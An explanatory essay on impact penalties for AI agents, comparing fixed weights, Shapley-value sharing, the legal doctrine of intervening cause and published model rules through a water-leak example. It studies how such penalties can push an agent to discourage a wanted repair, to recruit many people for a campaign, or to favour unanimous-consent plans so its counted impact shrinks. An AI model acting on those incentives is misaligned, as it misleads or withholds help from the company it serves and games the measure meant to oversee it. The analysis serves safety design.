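| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.835 | 0.97 | −0.015 |
| 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.235 | 0.91 | −6.015 |
| 1 | 0.035 | −0.515 | 0.835 | −13.515 |

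The plain message beats the campaigning one when w is above about 0.037, because the campaign's extra 90 units of change then lower its score by more than the half point the sensors earn. The plain message beats the vague one when w is below about 0.593. Between these values, the company gets a useful answer and no campaign, but only if it bars the discouraging message some other way, since that message beats the plain one by 1.35w points at every positive weight.

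With a uniform weight w, the agent loses μ points for each unit of direct change and a smaller penalty of wμ points for each unit that comes about through people. At a μ of 0.15, the two limits on w put wμ at about 0.006 and 0.089 points per unit. These are the same as the limits on μ when reactions count in full, so the weight doesn't give the company a wider range to aim for.

The weight does let the company keep a large penalty on direct changes. If the agent had digging machines and laid the sensors itself, it would still lose 15 points with w at 0.1. If the company had instead reduced μ to 0.015, the agent would lose only 1.5 points, about what it gains from the campaign.

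But the same difference rewards the agent for getting other people to do the work. At a w of 0.1, it loses 15 points if it lays the sensors itself and about 1.5 if it persuades the city to lay them. Persuading the city therefore cuts the penalty tenfold, compared with a thousandfold when reactions don't count at all. Raising w makes this reduction smaller but increases what the agent gains by discouraging the repair, and no value of w removes both incentives.

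A small weight can still help when combined with a bonus for a completed repair. When reactions counted in full, the bonus had to exceed 1.35 points, more than the agent gets for the correct location. At a w of 0.1, it only has to exceed 0.135. With a bonus of 0.2, the plain message scores 1.035, the discouraging one 0.97 and the campaigning one 0.185. The agent therefore sends the plain message, as the company wants, and the smaller bonus gives it less reason to exaggerate the case for digging.

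This is probably the best case for a partial weight, but it depends on the company knowing roughly how much change it wants. At a w of 0.1, the agent will not send a message worth 1 point if it leads people to cause more than about 66 units of change. If the company later asks whether to replace its whole network, and the right answer would lead to 1,000 units of change, the agent would lose 15 points for giving it. The company would need a new weight for that question and would have to choose it before knowing the answer.

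### Dividing the change with the Shapley value

Turner suspected that the Shapley value might resolve his trade-off between clinginess and scapegoating. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide a group's joint gains among its members. Applied to an impact penalty, it replaces the designer's fixed weight with a share based on each party's contribution.

To calculate the agent's share, the designer lists the parties in every possible order and adds them one at a time. The agent's contribution in a given order is the extra change that occurs when it joins the parties ahead of it. Its Shapley value is the average over all the orders:

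φ = (1/N!) Σ [v(B with the agent) − v(B)]

Here N is the number of parties, B is the group ahead of the agent in a given order, and v is the change that occurs if only that group acts. The sum runs over all N! orders.

Suppose the repair needs both the agent, which knows where the leak is, and an engineer, who can dig. Neither can cause the 10 units of change alone. The agent adds nothing if it comes first and 10 units if it comes after the engineer. The average is 5, so the agent is penalized for 5 units and the plain message scores 0.235. In Turner's example, where a machine pushes a vase and a human then breaks it, this method would penalize the machine for half the breakage. His repeated-choice formula penalized it for all of the breakage, and his general formula for none.

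If a result needs the agent and all n people, the agent adds something only when it comes last, which happens in one of every n + 1 orders. So 1/(n + 1) of the change counts as the agent's impact. This fraction works like a fixed weight, except that it shrinks as more people take part. The next table shows what happens to the campaigning message.

| People the campaign needs | Change the agent pays for | Total (U) |
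|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −6.015 |
| 11 | 8.3 | 0.235 |
| 12 | 7.7 | 0.331 |
| 26 | 3.7 | 0.929 |
| 99 | 1 | 1.335 |

A large effect counts less against the agent when it is spread over more people. With eleven people, the campaigning message ties with a plain message that needs one engineer, and with twelve it scores higher. The discouraging message still scores highest at that point. It leads to 1 unit of change, which the agent shares with one person, so its total is 0.91. The campaigning message scores higher than that too once it needs 26 people.

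Large projects generally need more people. If every 10 units of change require one more person, a project with n people causes 10n units, and the agent is penalized for 10n/(n + 1) of them, which is always less than 10. At a μ of 0.15, the agent would always lose less than 1.5 points for the digging, even if it covered the whole city, so a project worth 1.6 points would be worth starting at any size. This defeats the safeguard in Armstrong and Levinstein's formula, where the score has an upper limit and the penalty doesn't.

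The discount is much smaller if people can replace one another. If any one of twelve crews could do the repair, the agent would add the full 10 units in every order except those where it came first, so it would be penalized for twelve thirteenths of the change. Or suppose a council of twelve has to approve the sensors. If a majority of seven is enough, the agent is penalized for six thirteenths of the 100 units, and the campaign scores about −5.4. If the vote must be unanimous, the agent is penalized for only one thirteenth, and the campaign scores 0.331. The agent would therefore prefer plans that need everyone's consent, because its penalty would be smallest where people had set up the strictest safeguard.

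The share also depends on whom the designer counts as a party. Half of the campaign counts as the agent's impact if the water company is a single party, but only a thirteenth does if the company is twelve employees who all have to cooperate. The list of parties is an input to Shapley's formula, so the formula can't determine which description is right.

Forecasting is also difficult. The calculation needs an estimate of what each possible group would do if everyone else did nothing, and the agent and twelve people can form 8,192 groups. Many of these situations would never arise, such as a crew starting work while its managers, the council and the agent are all inactive.

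The calculation also doesn't depend on how the agent got people to take part. The agent is penalized for 5 units whether it informs the engineer or threatens him. A designer who wants manipulated reactions to count in full would need a separate test for manipulation.

### When a later act breaks the chain in law

Courts have an older method for handling harm that passes through someone else's decision, the doctrine of intervening cause, under which a later act can break the chain of responsibility between a wrongdoer's conduct and the harm that follows. CLIC's *Legal causation*, a page on a Hong Kong legal information site, explains that a third party's conduct may do this if it is deliberate, or so unreasonable that it eclipses the original negligence. Casemine's *The Doctrine of Supervening Cause* quotes a 1992 decision of the Supreme Court of Minnesota on the same point. A person whose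 carelessness put someone in a position to be injured may still not be liable if an intervening event caused the injury.

The main exception is for acts that the wrongdoer could have foreseen. According to Oxford University Press' *Chapter 8 Key facts checklists*, a summary for law students, the effect of a third party's act depends on how reasonable or foreseeable it was. For example, someone who hands car keys to an obviously drunk driver can expect a crash, so the driver's decision to set off is unlikely to excuse them. Courts also consider whether the later act was deliberate.

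Applied to an impact penalty, the doctrine would set w to 0 when a later act breaks the chain and to 1 when it doesn't. In the leak example, the factors conflict. The crew digs deliberately, which favors 0, but digging is a reasonable and foreseeable response to learning where a leak is, which favors 1. If foreseeability decides, the plain message again scores −0.515. The doctrine also doesn't distinguish the repair from the campaign, because the city would lay the sensors just as deliberately as the crew digs, and an agent that planned the campaign would have foreseen them.

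The exception could also widen as the agent becomes more capable. Courts usually ask what a reasonable person could have foreseen. If the penalty instead depended on what the agent itself could foresee, a very good forecaster would be responsible for almost everything people did after reading its messages.

This causes less trouble in law because the question comes up only when someone has suffered harm, and in negligence cases only when the defendant was also careless. A water company has no reason to sue an adviser over a repair it wanted. A general impact penalty applies to all change, so applying the doctrine there would assign responsibility for repairs as well as injuries.

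Even with those restrictions, lawyers have disagreed about how to apply the doctrine. *Proximate Cause Explained*, an essay in the University of Chicago Law Review, describes a test from the Harvard law professor Joseph Beale. Beale applied it to an explosive that passes from a defendant to an adult and then to a child. He held that the defendant is not the legal cause of what the child does with the explosive, because the danger stopped being active once the adult had it. A court later adopted Beale's test in a very similar case but, as the legal scholar Leon Green pointed out, didn't apply it as Beale had. A designer turning such a test into a number would first have to decide which reading was correct.

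### Rules for deployed models

Companies that release language models also distinguish between harm a model does itself and harm that someone else does with its help. In the constitution for its model Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to judge its own direct harms more strictly than harms that other people freely cause with its help. It also asks the model to consider whether it would be a distant cause of the harm or a direct contributor. In effect, this gives a third party's free choice a weight between 0 and 1, but Anthropic doesn't set a number and expects the model to also consider other things, such as how severe the harm would be.

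OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the October 2025 edition of the company's public description of how its models should behave, is more specific. It lists harmful instructions, such as advice that helps a user carry out a violent act, as one of three main sources of risk. The model must not give detailed, actionable steps for seriously harmful activities such as making biological weapons, whatever reason the user gives. This rule gives the harm no less weight because another person would freely choose to cause it.

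For less dangerous information, the answer can depend on what the user has said. If someone asks for the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre, the model should calculate it. If they add that they want to build the bomb and need to buy enough explosives, the model should refuse. OpenAI says that helping then would implicitly endorse the plan, even though the model would give the same information in another context. The stated intention also makes harm more likely, but the reason OpenAI gives is about the model's part in the plan.

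Another rule, which resembles a baseline, lets the model translate or reformat most harmful material that the user supplies, because the user already has it and the extra risk is small. OpenAI leaves some later misuse, such as spam and scams, mainly to measures outside the model. It reasons that these harms depend on how people use the text, which the model often has no information about.

The 2025 edition also tells models to minimize side effects, especially irreversible ones, and to choose approaches that cause little disruption to users and others. Its examples include spending money, sending emails, deleting files and delegating work to another agent. None of them is a decision that a user makes after reading an answer. In a related example, a user is having difficulties with a colleague. The model may suggest ways to approach the colleague but must never message the colleague on its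 own initiative. The effect on the colleague could be the same either way, but when the model only makes suggestions, the user decides whether to act.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes the October 2026 revision of the Spec as organized around five values, including minimizing harm. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. Like the legal exception, this makes foreseeability important, but it concerns harmful consequences.

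Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) compares editions of the spec and describes a new instruction that the model should not get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. This is close to a ban on scapegoating, although it covers only things the model may not do itself. Mowshowitz also notes that OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level, which nobody outside the company can override, to a level where users can override it explicitly. A user can therefore ask for a disruptive repair.

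Both companies' rules guide a model's judgment about harm rather than numerically penalizing all change. Under these rules, the plain message needs no discount, because the company wants the repair and it harms nobody. The discouraging message would break OpenAI's rules on honesty. The campaigning message would probably break the 2025 edition's rule against a model pursuing its own aims, such as accumulating data or other resources. The rules can distinguish all three messages, which no value of w could do.

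But this works only if the model understands and follows the rules, and an impact penalty was supposed to help when it doesn't. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec.

### Whether responsibility should change the penalty

The main objection to any discount is that responsibility and predicted effect are different things. If twelve people help to dig up the city, each may deserve less blame than one person who did it alone, but the city is in the same condition. A designer who uses a penalty to prevent large changes wants to know how much will change, so the relevant number is the agent's forecast of 100 units, and dividing it by thirteen understates the effect.

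One reply is that the penalty is meant to give the agent good incentives, so it doesn't have to measure either thing accurately. Counting the whole predicted effect gives the agent a reason to prevent people from acting. The 10 units of digging are as real as the 100, but the company doesn't want the agent to treat them as damage. A discount is justified if it makes the agent behave better, whether or not it matches anyone's share of the blame.

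A discount may also reflect a real difference in risk. An engineer who receives a location from the agent can check it, postpone the work or stop halfway, while a machine that digs on the agent's command may offer no such chance. The forecast should already allow for people refusing, but forecasts can be wrong, and people who decide for themselves may catch the error. This reply fails if the agent has made people unable or unwilling to check its advice. It is also weaker when many people each do a small part of a project and nobody looks at the whole.

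The objection rules out the Shapley value as a safety measure. Adding people who must all take part reduces the agent's penalty, but it doesn't necessarily make the project safer or the forecast less reliable. A fixed weight is less vulnerable to the objection, because a campaign ten times the size still receives ten times the penalty. But a fixed weight is then justified on practical grounds, and the designer has to find a value that works.

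The water company could also set a limit of 50 units on the total change it expects from any message, counting people's reactions in full, and give those reactions a small weight when scoring messages below the limit. The limit would rule out the campaign no matter how many people took part. With w at 0.01, the discouraging message would score only 0.0135 points higher than the plain one, and a repair bonus of 0.02 would reverse the order. The agent could still campaign for sensors under a few districts as long as the expected change stayed below 50 units, and the company would have to raise the limit before asking about anything larger than a leak.
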